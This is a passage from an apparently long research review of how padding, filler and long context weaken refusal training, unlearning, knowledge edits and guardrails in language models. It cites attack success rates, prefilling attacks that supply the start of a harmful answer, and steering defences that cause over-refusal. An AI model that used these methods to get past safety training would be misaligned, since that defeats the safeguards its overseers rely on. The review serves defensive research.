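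Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, tested the role of attention. They put text naming the old answer, such as its Wikipedia summary, before test prompts, then copied hidden states from those runs into runs without the added text. Copying the subject's state in early layers mainly made the new answer less likely. Copying the last token's state in later layers made the old answer more likely than the new one. The edit thus seems to weaken in early layers and the old answer to emerge in later ones, much as in the two-part account.

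They then switched off the later attention heads that contributed most to the old answer. In Llama 3 8B edited with MEMIT, the old answer's average probability fell from 56.9% to 37.4%, while the new answer's rose only from 15.7% to 18.4%. These heads evidently help the old answer return, but switching them off doesn't restore the edit. The heads could also be copying the old answer from the prompt, which included it every time. An experiment on unlearned models found similar heads.

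Xie and colleagues built their test from cases in which the old answer had already returned after an edit, so their failure rates can be high even for a method that does well on average. With the Wikipedia summary before the prompt, 72.5% of edits made with AlphaEdit, a newer method, reverted. But *SUIT* (2025) reports that AlphaEdit succeeded in 88.6% of CHED tests that named the old answer, against 73.6% for MEMIT. That MEMIT score is far above the 46.4% that Park and colleagues found, so the two evaluations must differ in some way.

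### Whether the old answer is still there

If the old knowledge survives an edit, a method that contains no information about a fact should be able to recover it. Holmov and colleagues trained a single mask on one group of edits to set a small share of the edited weights to zero, then tested it on other edits. In three models edited with ROME and MEMIT, the mask made the old answer more likely than the new one for 68% to 82% of the unseen edits. The mask contained no information about those facts, so the old answers must have come from the model.

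Holmov and colleagues argue that an edit works by writing a strong signal that later attention layers weight more heavily than the old knowledge. If so, related words in the prompt could undermine the edit by competing for the same attention. Their mask doesn't test this, because it changes the weights, not the prompt.

Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, recovered edited models' old answers by changing only the input. They trained a prefix of 16 vectors on 1,000 edited facts, then put it in front of prompts for 1,000 other edited facts. Across three models and five editing methods, the edited model's top prediction matched the original model's for 80% of those facts. With a prefix made of ordinary text tokens, the figure was 49%.

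Baser and colleagues used one prefix for every fact, so an old answer can return without words related to it. This supports the claim that the knowledge remains but counts against the claim that related text is needed to revive it. They trained the prefix to bring back old answers, though, so it isn't filler. It may also improve recall in general, since prefixes trained on edited models raised average accuracy in *unedited* ones from 35.8% to 55.1%.

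Baser and colleagues also measured the size of MEMIT's correction, $\Delta k'$, with the prefix in place. It shrank by 82% in GPT-2 XL, 87% in GPT-J and 64% in Llama 3, but by similar amounts whether or not the prefix recovered the fact. A weaker correction is therefore not enough to recover a fact, and the model must also retrieve the old answer. Related words could help with that retrieval, but other text might too.

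### Edits and refusals

Irrelevant text has damaged some other interventions far more than random sentences damaged MEMIT. Padding tokens broke refusal in Llama 3.1 8B, and Hindi filler undid much of ELM's unlearning, though neither contained words related to the requests. In the LongGuard tests, Wikipedia passages close in subject to the unsafe text did slightly less damage than random ones. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, however, found that related long context weakened refusal more than unrelated context did.

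Edits and refusals may fail differently because they compete with different things. An edited answer competes with the original one, and a related word can favour either. A refusal competes with the model's general tendency to answer, and the harmful request is enough to prompt an answer, so filler would only have to weaken the refusal. Much the same applies when an unlearned model is given a multiple-choice question, since the question names the subject and lists the correct answer.

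That can't be the whole difference, because "Tim Cook, who works for" also prompts the old answer by itself. Edits may have larger margins than refusals. ROME pushed the new answer's probability in GPT-2 XL far above the original answer's earlier probability, whereas refusal training may leave many requests close to the point where the model would comply. If so, a modest loss of strength would break a refusal, but an edit would fail only if something also favoured the old answer.

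The input-region view offers another explanation for MEMIT's resistance to irrelevant sentences. MEMIT prepares its edits with random text in front of the prompt, so irrelevant sentences resemble the conditions it was designed for. Typical refusal examples have no such text before the request. The resistance could therefore come from this preparation and have little to do with how edits differ from refusals. Running CHED on edits made without the random text would show how much it contributes.

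The editing experiments also used much less text than many of the safety experiments. CHED sentences have at most 20 words, and Yan and colleagues' unrelated passages had 512 tokens, while the guardrail tests went up to 32,000 words. MEMIT's small losses after short passages don't show that its edits would survive inputs as long as those in the guardrail tests.

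## Whether length, share or meaning of the filler does the damage

Each of the four explanations allows filler to weaken an intervention, so one more case in which it does so won't decide between them. They disagree about which filler should do the most damage at a given length. In their simplest forms, they predict:

| Added text | Limited input region | Attention dilution | General impairment | Revival by related text |
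|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | Large loss | Loss grows as the request's share shrinks | Loss grows with length, and other abilities fall too | Little loss |
| Coherent unrelated text | Smaller loss than random tokens | Same as random tokens | Same as random tokens | Little loss |
| Related text | Smaller loss than unrelated text | Larger loss, because it competes harder for attention | Same as unrelated text | Largest loss |
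| Foreign script | Large loss | Same as other text with as many tokens | Same as other text with as many tokens | Little loss |
| Copies of the request | Little loss | No loss | Same as filler of that length | Unclear, since the request itself can suggest the old answer |
| Filler after the request, not before | Depends on the order in the training data | No difference | Larger loss, if distance is the problem | No difference |

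Defenders of each view could revise many of these predictions. For example, random tokens might attract less attention than prose and so dilute the request less.

### Seven fillers at the same length

Kim and colleagues ran the widest comparison of different content at matched length. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models on their 50 filtered requests, with up to 128,000 tokens in front. The added text included harmful questions and answers, harmless ones, an equal mixture, a single exchange repeated hundreds of times, essays by the programmer Paul Graham, and dummy Latin. The Latin came either as prose or arranged as questions and answers. These are the attack success rates for two of the models:

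| Added text | Llama 3.1 70B, 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | Qwen 2.5 7B, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions and answers | 0% | 4% | 85% | 87% |
| Half harmful, half harmless | 7% | 2% | 68% | 50% |
| Harmless questions and answers | 57% | 1% | 33% | 71% |
| One harmless exchange, repeated | 54% | 32% | 85% | 8% |
| Dummy Latin as questions and answers | 58% | 0% | 76% | 10% |
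| Essays | 86% | 47% | 15% | 68% |
| Dummy Latin as prose | 48% | 28% | 95% | 18% |

With no added text, the Llama model answered about 3% of the requests harmfully and the Qwen model about 10%.

Kim and colleagues conclude that context length matters more than content, and some of their comparisons support this. When they filled 128,000 tokens with 128 long harmful examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones, Llama 3.1 70B's attack success rate was 88%, 85% and 80% respectively. The subject of the examples also usually made little difference to this model at this length. Five of the six subjects gave rates between 78% and 100%, but discrimination gave 43%.

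The table supports a narrower conclusion, that most fillers did damage at some length, but the length depended on both the filler and the model. At 128,000 tokens, the rate for Llama 3.1 70B was 15% with essays and 95% with Latin prose, while the rate for Qwen 2.5 7B was 68% with essays and 18% with the Latin. The number of harmful examples also mattered at shorter lengths. With about 8,000 tokens of them, the Llama model's rate was 6% for long examples, 2% for medium ones and 68% for short ones. Each rate is based on fifty requests, which gives a margin of error of up to 14 points, far too small to explain differences this large.

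The rates also rose and fell as the prompts grew. Kim and colleagues describe an early peak at 512 to 1,024 tokens, then a long stretch in which attacks mostly failed, then another rise near the maximum length. With harmful examples, the rate for Llama 3.1 70B went from 3% to 49% at about 500 tokens, fell to zero at 4,000 and reached 85% at 128,000. With essays, the early peak came later, between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens.

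Some models had no rebound. Llama 3.1 8B reached 44% with 8,000 tokens of essays, but none of the fillers took it above 6% at 128,000 tokens. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the researchers tested with its safety filters off, peaked at 49% with essays and fell below 1% at the longest length. In these models, harm did not simply increase with the amount of filler.

### The instruction that came with the filler

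The study's main weakness as evidence about filler is that all the rates above come from prompts that already contained an adversarial instruction, so they don't measure the effect of filler alone.

Kim and colleagues also tried a harmless instruction, and the early weak point disappeared, with no model answering more than 2% of the requests at up to about 16,000 tokens of harmful examples. At 128,000 tokens, the rate reached 92% for Qwen 2.5 7B, 78% for Llama 3.1 70B and 22% for Qwen 2.5 14B, but stayed at or below about 4% for the other three models. Their tables include this instruction only with harmful examples, so the results don't show how harmless text affects an ordinary prompt.

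The adversarial instruction might even explain the middle stretch. It came at the start of the prompt, followed by the added text and then the request. As the added text grew, it would have taken attention from both the instruction and the request, and the instruction might have lost its effect first. Moving the instruction to just before the request would test this. The rebound probably has another cause, because it also appeared with the harmless instruction.

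Some of the rebound may come from the scoring. GPT-4o judged the replies. In an earlier check, it had agreed with the correct labels on 96% of a sample of 500 question-and-answer pairs. Its guidelines stated that the requests were almost always harmful and that it should decide whether the model had accepted or rejected them. It might therefore have counted a rambling reply with no refusal as harmful. Such replies are most likely near a model's context limit, where the rebound occurred, but the published rates don't show how common they were.

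### Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning

Kim and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B before instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Harmful examples made the untuned model more likely to give harmful answers, while harmless examples had little effect. The tuned model resisted harmful examples better but was more vulnerable to harmless ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that improving one kind of resistance may have weakened the other.

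This is the closest the study comes to a control without safety training. An untuned model mostly continues the pattern in its prompt, so after hundreds of harmless exchanges it may produce harmless text without refusing anything. Instruction tuning teaches a model to answer questions and follow instructions as well as to refuse. The tuned model may have given more harmful answers because it was better at following the adversarial instruction.

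A better control would be a model trained on the same instruction data with the refusals left out. It would be just as willing to answer questions, so any remaining difference would come from the refusal examples. The tables for this experiment don't include the untuned model's rates, so readers can't calculate the retained effect even for the comparison that Kim and colleagues made.

### The cost of length alone

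Researchers have tried to measure the effect of length by replacing the filler with blanks or masking it. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Yufeng Du and colleagues replaced the filler with spaces. With 30,000 spaces, performance still fell by up to 20% for Llama 3 8B and 17% for a Mistral model. They found a similar result when they masked the filler so that the model couldn't attend to it, which seemed to be good evidence that length impairs models generally.

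*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) disputes that reading of the masked results. With 32,000 tokens of visible neutral filler, accuracy at finding a piece of information was between 96% and 99%. Masking the same filler cut it to between 48% and 54%. Masked tokens still take up positions in the prompt, so they leave a long gap between the tokens the model can read, a kind of gap that was absent from its training. The loss from masking therefore includes the effect of this gap and doesn't measure the effect of length alone.

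Spaces aren't neutral filler either. Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small open model, scored 59.1% on a general knowledge test with no filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0% with 4,096 tokens of spaces. The larger drop with spaces looks more like a failure on unusual input than an effect of length, so general abilities, like narrow interventions, may hold up only within a limited region of inputs.

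The dispute also affects the interpretation of LongGuard, where hiding the filler raised detection of unsafe text by about 22 points. If hiding the filler left similar gaps, those gaps probably lowered detection, so the visible filler may have reduced it by more than 22 points.

### Why the length and dilution results can both hold

A request of $r$ tokens with $f$ tokens of filler makes up a share

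$$s = \frac{r}{r+f}$$

of the prompt. If $r$ stays fixed, adding filler raises the length and lowers the share at the same time. A 20-token request makes up 0.5% of a 4,000-token prompt and about 0.016% of one with 128,000 tokens. In Kim and colleagues' design, then, an effect of length could just as well be an effect of share.

Longer inputs may weaken guardrails mostly through dilution, because filler shrinks the unsafe text's share of the input. Chen and colleagues separated length from share by repeating the unsafe text, which removed most of the drop in detection. In their ordinary filler tests, guardrails caught 73.7% of unsafe prompts when the unsafe text made up at least half the input, and 31.7% when it made up less than 0.5%. This comparison can't separate the two causes by itself, because inputs with a very low share were also usually long.

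The kind of filler also matters, apart from its length and share. Chen and colleagues put the same 800 samples, some safe and some unsafe, into three kinds of text. At 250 words, six guardrails caught 83.7% of the unsafe samples surrounded by computer code but only 68.7% of those surrounded by chat conversations. At 32,000 words, the figures were 49.0% and 27.3%. Length and share were the same for code and chat, so the difference must come from the content or format. Chat may compete more strongly for attention because it resembles the prompts and replies that guardrails are trained to classify, while a harmful request may stand out against code.

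### Related text and foreign scripts

The evidence that related text does extra damage is strongest for knowledge editing. Park and colleagues' comparison with random sentences supports it, as do the results for three editing methods in *SUIT*. All three had their lowest success rates when the added sentence contained a word related to the old answer, at 70.4% for MEMIT, 87.9% for AlphaEdit and 91.2% for SUIT. The rates were modestly higher, by 4.5 to 7.4 points, with the most favourable kind of sentence for each method.

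Related text could make a model less likely to refuse by encouraging it to continue with the subject, or more likely to refuse by alerting it that the subject is dangerous. Hadeliya and colleagues worried about the second effect when they chose related articles for their agents, since background reading on propaganda could make an agent more likely to refuse a disinformation task. GPT-4.1-nano's scores with related articles fell between its scores with fiction and with random tokens, and they don't show which effect was stronger.

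The effect of script is usually hard to separate from the effect of language, but people write Hindi both in its own script and in Latin letters. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared the two scripts in 16 training runs, using two unlearning methods, RMU and SimNPO, and testing 318 facts about 20 authors. Unlearning suppressed the answers much more when the training and test questions used the same script. The answer's negative log-probability, which grows as the answer becomes less likely, rose by 8.26 more with RMU and 6.05 more with SimNPO than when the scripts differed.

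That result supports the idea that RMU works only on a limited region of inputs, because the language and the facts were the same in both scripts. But RMU resisted Hindi filler in Jang and colleagues' experiments, so it may depend on the script of the question but not on the script of the filler before it. The models and tasks differed, so a direct comparison would have to change the two scripts separately in the same model.

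### Retained effects in unlearned models

Jang and colleagues' results allow rough estimates of how much unlearning survived each filler, assuming filler does not change the unmodified models' scores. Without modification, Zephyr 7B scores 66.5% and, according to Doshi and Stickland, Llama 3 8B Instruct scores 71.0%.

| Unlearned model | English filler | Latin filler | Hindi filler |
|---|---|---|---|
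| Zephyr 7B, ELM | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, ELM | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| Zephyr 7B, RMU | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, PB&J | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Zephyr with ELM scores 0.25 instead of 0.31 with Hindi filler in Jang and colleagues' other evaluation. The Llama estimates are less certain because they combine scores from two studies that used different prompts and scoring methods.

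If Hindi filler lowered the unmodified Zephyr's score to 60%, ELM's retained effect would fall from 0.31 to 0.14 and RMU's from 1.02 to 0.84. The gap between the two methods would stay at about 0.70, because both calculations use this unknown score in the same way and have nearly equal denominators. The comparison between methods therefore depends much less on the unknown score than either estimate does.

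Short filler made of solved problems gives another case to calculate. Doshi and Stickland used RMU to make Llama 3 8B Instruct forget biology, which lowered its score on biology questions from 69.6% to 13.6%. When they put five solved questions about jurisprudence in front, the score rose to 37.6%. If the unmodified model would still have scored 69.6%, the retained effect is

$$\frac{69.6-37.6}{69.6-13.6} \approx 0.57.$$

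But without the unrelated examples, the unlearned model often failed to give a valid answer. Adding them raised the share of questions it answered from about 40% to 89%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 34.2% to 42.4%. The retained effect is 0.77 when only answered questions are counted, so nearly half of the apparent loss came from the examples restoring the answer format. Doshi and Stickland also reported only the most effective of many prompts for each model, so a typical set of unrelated examples probably did less damage.

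### Results for each kind of filler

The next table has the same rows as the predictions, with one result for each kind of intervention. A dash means none of the studies discussed so far tested that combination. The refusal figures from Kim and colleagues come from prompts with the adversarial instruction.

| Added text | Refusal | Unlearning | Knowledge editing | Guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
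| Random tokens or dummy Latin | Llama 3.1 70B: attack success 2% to 95% | ELM on Zephyr: accuracy 30% to 38% | – | – |
| Coherent unrelated text | Llama 3.1 70B: attack success 3% to 91% with 8,000 tokens | ELM on Zephyr: accuracy 30% to 35% | MEMIT: success 99% to 92–94% | Detection 76% to 25% |
| Related text | Weaker refusal than with unrelated text | – | MEMIT: success 91% to 73% | Slightly less damage than unrelated text |
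| Foreign script | – | ELM on Zephyr: accuracy 30% to 55% | – | Detection 72% to 39% with Chinese |
| Copies of the request | – | – | – | Detection 85% to 68% |
| Filler after the request, not before | Agents lost ability faster | – | – | Detection best with unsafe prompts at either end |

Ten of the 24 cells are empty. The most important missing tests are those with copies of the request, because without them nobody can tell whether length or share weakens refusal, unlearning or edits. Position is harder to test for edits, because prompts such as "Tim Cook, who works for" stop where the answer should start, so filler can't be placed after them.

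No single explanation fits every row of the table. Safety fine-tuning and model edits probably fail for different reasons, so testing refusals alone wouldn't show why edits fail.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would vary length, share, relatedness and script independently, and would run the unmodified model in every condition. Repeating the request makes it possible to set its share separately from the total length. A 20-token request would need these numbers of copies:

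| Total length | Request makes up 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| 16,000 tokens | 8 | 80 | 400 |
| 128,000 tokens | 64 | 640 | 3,200 |

The rest of each prompt would be Hindi filler, written in Devanagari or Latin letters and either related or unrelated to the request. That gives 36 conditions for each model, plus the clean prompt. Researchers would need to count tokens with each model's tokeniser, because the two scripts split into different numbers of tokens.

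Repeating the request might have its own effect, perhaps by making a model notice it more. Two prompts in the table can test this, because 50 copies make up half of a 2,000-token prompt, while 64 copies make up only 1% of a 128,000-token prompt. If the number of copies mattered most, the two prompts should give similar results.

The control for unlearning and editing is the model before the change. The control for refusal is a model trained on the same instruction data without the refusals. Every prompt would carry the same ordinary, harmless instruction. The researchers would also ask the models to name the subject of each request, to test whether they still understood it. Using 1,000 requests would keep the standard error of each rate below 1.6 points, whereas with 50 requests it could reach 7 points.

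If the retained effect fell with the request's share but hardly changed with length, dilution would be the most likely cause. If it fell with length at every share, and the models also got worse at naming the subject, general impairment would be more likely. If related text did more damage than unrelated text at the same length and share, that would support revival, especially if text related to the *new* answer did less harm to an edit. Rerunning some conditions with the filler after the request would show whether distance adds to the damage.

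A difference between the scripts would suggest a limited input region, but it could also arise because one script draws more attention. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could retrain the model with one script as filler, then test it with the other at the same length and share. The improvement should carry over to the new script if the model had learned to attend more strongly to harmful requests, but should mostly disappear if training had only added one more kind of prompt to the input region.

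## Where in the model and the prompt an intervention acts

The four explanations also disagree about where an intervention acts. Researchers often call safety training or an edit "localised", but the word has at least four meanings. An intervention can be localised:

- in the weights, if a small share of the model's parameters carries it
- along the prompt, if it depends on a few of the tokens that the model reads
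- along the output, if it changes only a few of the tokens that the model writes
- over possible inputs, if it changes the model's behaviour on some prompts and not on others.

Attention dilution matters most for interventions that are localised along the prompt, while the input-region view is about localisation over inputs. The same intervention can be narrow in one sense and broad in another:

| Intervention | Weights | Prompt | Output | Inputs |
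|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety instruction | None changed | The instruction's own tokens | Any token | Any prompt that includes it |
| MEMIT edit | A few layers | Mainly the subject's name | Wherever the new answer belongs | Prompts that mention the subject |
| Small adapter | Far below 1% | Every token | Every token | Potentially all |
| Refusal training | Often all, but some matter more | Mainly the tokens that make a request harmful | Mainly the first few tokens | Harmful requests |

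The model uses a changed weight to process every token, so the prompt column shows where the change makes a difference. For example, MEMIT's new matrix multiplies the key of every token in the prompt, but the correction it adds is close to zero unless that key resembles the key of an edited fact.

### Which weights carry refusal

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, looked for where refusal is located in the weights by copying selected weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. They did this with two pairs of open models and tested the hybrids on harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered.

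Copying the feed-forward weights restored much more refusal than copying the attention weights. In the pair based on Qwen, the hybrid with copied feed-forward weights refused 19, 17 and 27 of the 30 requests in each of three tests, while the hybrid with copied attention weights refused 5, 2 and 10. In the pair based on Llama, the feed-forward hybrid refused 21, 4 and 17, and the attention hybrid refused 5, 0 and 0. The researchers also added feed-forward weights four layers at a time, choosing the most useful block at each step. They chose layers 8 to 11 first in all six searches.

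In five of the six searches, adding another trained block sometimes reduced refusals. The blocks therefore depend on one another, and it would be too strong to say that refusal is stored in those four layers. The feed-forward weights also caused over-refusal. The Qwen hybrid with these weights declined 11 of 30 harmless requests, while the attention hybrid declined none.

These results and the LongGuard finding that fine-tuning strengthens certain attention heads can both be true. Feed-forward networks change the hidden states from which later layers compute their attention scores, so new feed-forward weights can redirect attention without any change to the attention weights. The transplants don't show which weights fail when filler is added. Running the same hybrids on padded requests would test this and take little compute.

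### A book about horses

The best evidence about where in the prompt an intervention acts comes from *Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026). In September 2026 they compared written safety instructions, which occupy one place in the prompt, with small additions to the model that act at every token. Their main model was Qwen3.5-4B (4.66 billion parameters).

One kind of addition was a low-rank adapter. Instead of retraining a large weight matrix $W$, the trainer leaves it frozen and learns two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

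$$W \leftarrow W + BA.$$

In this model, Lowet and Kurzeja put one pair of $A$ and $B$ in each of eight attention layers. Each $W$ they adapted has 4,096 columns and 2,560 rows, or about 10.5 million weights. $A$ has only 4 rows and $B$ only 4 columns, so together they have 26,624 weights.

The other additions were steering vectors, which leave the weights alone and change the hidden states. The simplest version adds the same vector $v$ to the hidden state $h$ of every token. Lowet and Kurzeja built one by averaging a model's hidden states on 128 harmful prompts and on 128 harmless ones, then taking the difference. They also trained a gated version:

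$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot h + b)\,v.$$

The vector $w$ and the number $b$ determine how strongly the gate opens for a given token, $v$ is the direction in which the hidden state moves, and $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. This is the same gate that illustrated the input-region view, with a direction added. Each of the model's 32 layers has one.

The training data for the adapters and gated vectors was about 18,000 synthetic documents (45 million tokens) in which AI characters behave according to Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. None of the documents contained a jailbreak or a directly harmful request. A control set of the same size was based on a handbook about careful work, with no ethical content. Subtracting the control adapter from the constitutional one gave a difference adapter, meant to keep the values and remove the writing style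 that both sets shared. The difference adapter has about 426,000 parameters, or 0.01% of the model.

For the padding test, Lowet and Kurzeja put up to 65,536 tokens of *The Horse in History*, a book from 1908, before harmful requests written in an adversarial format. When there was a safety instruction, it came before the book. The model with no added defence resisted this share of the requests:

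| Tokens of the book | 0 | 8,192 | 16,384 | 32,768 | 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests resisted | 44.8% | 52.5% | 50.6% | 45.9% | 35.9% |

Without the book, a short safety instruction raised resistance by about 21 points and a long one based on the constitution by 43. The simple steering vector raised it by 34, and the difference adapters raised it by about 55, stopping nearly every attack. As the book got longer, the instructions helped less and eventually left the model less resistant than it was with the same book text and no instruction. The adapters and steering vectors kept working at every length.

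Lowet and Kurzeja conclude that moving a defence from the prompt to the hidden states avoids the decay completely. The result partly fits attention dilution, since a distant instruction should receive less attention as the text after it grows. But dilution should not push the instruction's benefit below zero. The reversal may have occurred because the short instruction also told the model to help fully with legitimate requests, and that part may have kept its effect longer than the rest.

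The experiment also changed two things at once, because a longer book both lengthened the prompt and moved the instruction further from the request. Placing the book before the instruction would change only the prompt's length. Only eight of this model's 32 layers use ordinary softmax attention. The rest keep a running summary of the text, which can lose an early instruction in other ways.

The test used a single family of attacks. Lowet and Kurzeja left out three others because padding alone changed the undefended model's results on them too much to allow a clear comparison. That is a sensible reason, but the additions have therefore passed this test only where the undefended model's results were fairly stable under padding.

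### Why acting at every token is not enough

An intervention can act at every token and still weaken when filler is added. Ordinary refusal training changes weights that the model uses at every token, yet it weakens in many of the studies described earlier. For example, the undefended Qwen model had its own safety training in its weights, and its resistance fell from 52.5% to 35.9% as the book text grew from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens.

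The control adapters are a more direct counterexample. They had the same size and form as the constitutional adapters and acted at the same tokens. But without padding, they lowered resistance to the same attacks by 37 to 44 points, and they remained harmful at every padding length. An intervention's effect at each token evidently matters at least as much as the number of tokens it reaches.

The training data could have made the difference. Lowet and Kurzeja first trained adapters and steering vectors on harmful requests, contrasting refused ones with successful jailbreaks, and found that the adapters and vectors worked poorly on unfamiliar attacks. The constitutional documents cover much more varied situations. Variety alone can't explain the improvement, because the control documents were about equally varied, so the ethical content must have mattered too.

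Broad data may not be necessary for resisting padding, since the simple steering vector also resisted padding and came from just 256 short prompts. The broad data seems to have helped more against attackers who adapt over many turns. Against them, the difference adapters and gated vectors were over three times as effective as the simple vector.

The simple vector is added in the same way whatever the input. In the earlier example of a gate, refusal required a score of 2, harmful prompts scored 3, and padding lowered them to 1.5. If a steering vector adds 1 to every prompt's score, the padded harmful prompt reaches 2.5 and the model refuses again. But a harmless question about how to kill a computer process might score 1.5 without padding. The vector would raise that score to 2.5 too, and the model would refuse the question, because the intervention doesn't use context to distinguish harmless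 requests from harmful ones.

The measured side effects fit this account. The difference adapters, the difference gated vectors and the simple vector raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points. The increase varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random seed. On one test of harmless questions, the difference adapters raised refusals by 7, 16 and 35 points in three runs. The difference adapters also lowered the pass rate on a coding test by about 21 points, from 45.8%.

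*SafeSteer* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a steered model refused consistently regardless of context but also refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. A second model, trained to adopt the first one's safety behaviour, did not over-refuse. Testing the second model with filler would show whether a model can learn to refuse consistently across contexts without also refusing harmless instructions.

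The gated vectors are harder to explain in this way, because their gates could have closed when the model processed text about horses. Training made that less likely, because every gate started open and the objective penalised any gate that stayed almost shut throughout a document. About 40 million of the 45 million training tokens also came from stories, so a long stretch of book prose was not very different from the training data. The results at 65,536 tokens are impressive given that no training document was longer than 8,192, but Hindi text or random tokens would be a harder test of the input-region view.

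*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) measures how much each prompt token affects the probability of the words in a refusal, using one run of the model for the whole prompt and one more for each token. Without adding a new defence, the same measurement on padded requests could show whether the harmful words lose influence or the filler gains influence.

### Traces of fine-tuning on unrelated text

On the input-region view, a narrow intervention changes behaviour only on certain inputs. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (October 2025) found, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, that the hidden states change on other inputs too. They studied 33 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, that they or other researchers had fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as teaching the model false facts about baking or making it give risky financial advice.

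They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and compared their hidden states at the middle layer. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference:

$$\delta = \text{average of } (h_{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_{\text{original}}).$$

The subject of the fine-tuning was often recognizable in $\delta$, which should have been close to zero or meaningless if fine-tuning had affected only relevant inputs. When Minder and colleagues translated $\delta$ into words, 20% to 80% of the top words were related to that subject, depending on the model. When they added a scaled-up $\delta$ to the hidden states while the model answered an unrelated question, the answer resembled the fine-tuning data.

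They then gave the results to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to identify the purpose of each model's training. The agent could ask the models five questions, and it identified the broad purpose in 91% of cases. An agent without the hidden-state results did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

The traces also affect what the models predict. In three models, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the hidden state along $\delta$ with the original model's value. All three became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary web text. The researchers suspect overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its errors by predicting baking-related words more often, whatever the context.

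This rules out the simplest form of the input-region view for these models, since the internal change also occurs on text unrelated to the training. But the change in behaviour can still be limited to some inputs. A hidden state can shift by the same amount on every input and change the answer only where the model was already close to a threshold. The region would then be the set of inputs where the answer changes, and filler might defeat the intervention by outweighing the shift rather than by preventing it from occurring.

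Refusal training may not leave the same kind of trace. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after broad chat training, and the traces they did find generally faded at later positions in the text. Mixing ordinary text into the narrow fine-tuning data removed most of the effect, and even one ordinary sample for every ten narrow ones reduced it greatly. Methods such as RMU should also leave a weaker trace, because they keep hidden states on ordinary text close to their original values.

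That last point suggests a trade-off. Trainers add ordinary data to keep a narrow change from spreading, but this may also teach the model which prompts the change shouldn't apply to. The mixed training sets in *Conditional misalignment* had something like this effect, since the models behaved well on standard questions and badly on prompts that resembled the insecure code. Ordinary data might also make an intervention more vulnerable to *irrelevant* text, but this is a guess. One could test it by adding irrelevant text to the prompts given to Minder and colleagues' models at each mixing ratio.

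### The first few words of a refusal

Refusal training mainly changes how an answer begins, as Qi, Panda and colleagues showed in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (ICLR 2025).

They took 330 harmful requests with harmful answers already written out, and compared the safety-trained and untrained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. At each point in the answer, they measured how differently the two versions would continue, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

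$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

$P(v)$ and $Q(v)$ are the probabilities that the trained and untrained models give to token $v$. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the trained model gives one of them 95%. The divergence is about 2.0 if the untrained model gives that token 10%, and about 0.02 if the untrained model gives it 90%.

In both pairs of models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model continued it much as the untrained one would. When Qi and colleagues supplied the start of a harmful answer, the success rate of attacks on the trained models rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied part got longer.

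Such a small change can produce safe behaviour because an untrained model already knows how to continue a refusal. Here is how often the untrained models answered harmfully when the researchers supplied the opening words:

| Opening words | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
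| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

A shortcut in training is therefore to make the opening more likely and leave the rest of the answer to the model's earlier abilities. The trained versions do open their answers in very uniform ways. The trained Llama model began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

### Why later tokens change so little

Later work explains the shortcut by looking at which tokens training pushes up most strongly. In ordinary fine-tuning, the gradient pushes up the logit of the correct token in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives it. If, before fine-tuning, the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.01, the push is 0.99. If it gives a later word a probability of 0.99, because the sentence could hardly continue another way, the push is 0.01.

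Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) formalize this idea as a theorem in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They assume that before safety training, the model gives the next token a probability close to 1 after some point in an answer, in both refusals and harmful answers. Under this assumption, they prove that safety training with a small enough step size leaves the model's predictions after that point nearly unchanged, so the model can still continue a harmful answer.

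The assumption is stronger than the paper's measurements support. In two Llama models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off nearer 0.5 than 1. That is high for open-ended text, where many wordings are possible, but it still leaves about half the maximum push. The theorem therefore explains why later tokens change less, but it doesn't show that they should hardly change at all.

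Reinforcement learning has a related problem, which Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, analyses. Let $H_t$ be the harm one would expect from the finished answer after seeing its first $t$ tokens, including $y_t$. The token at position $t$ contributes

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(H_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)$$

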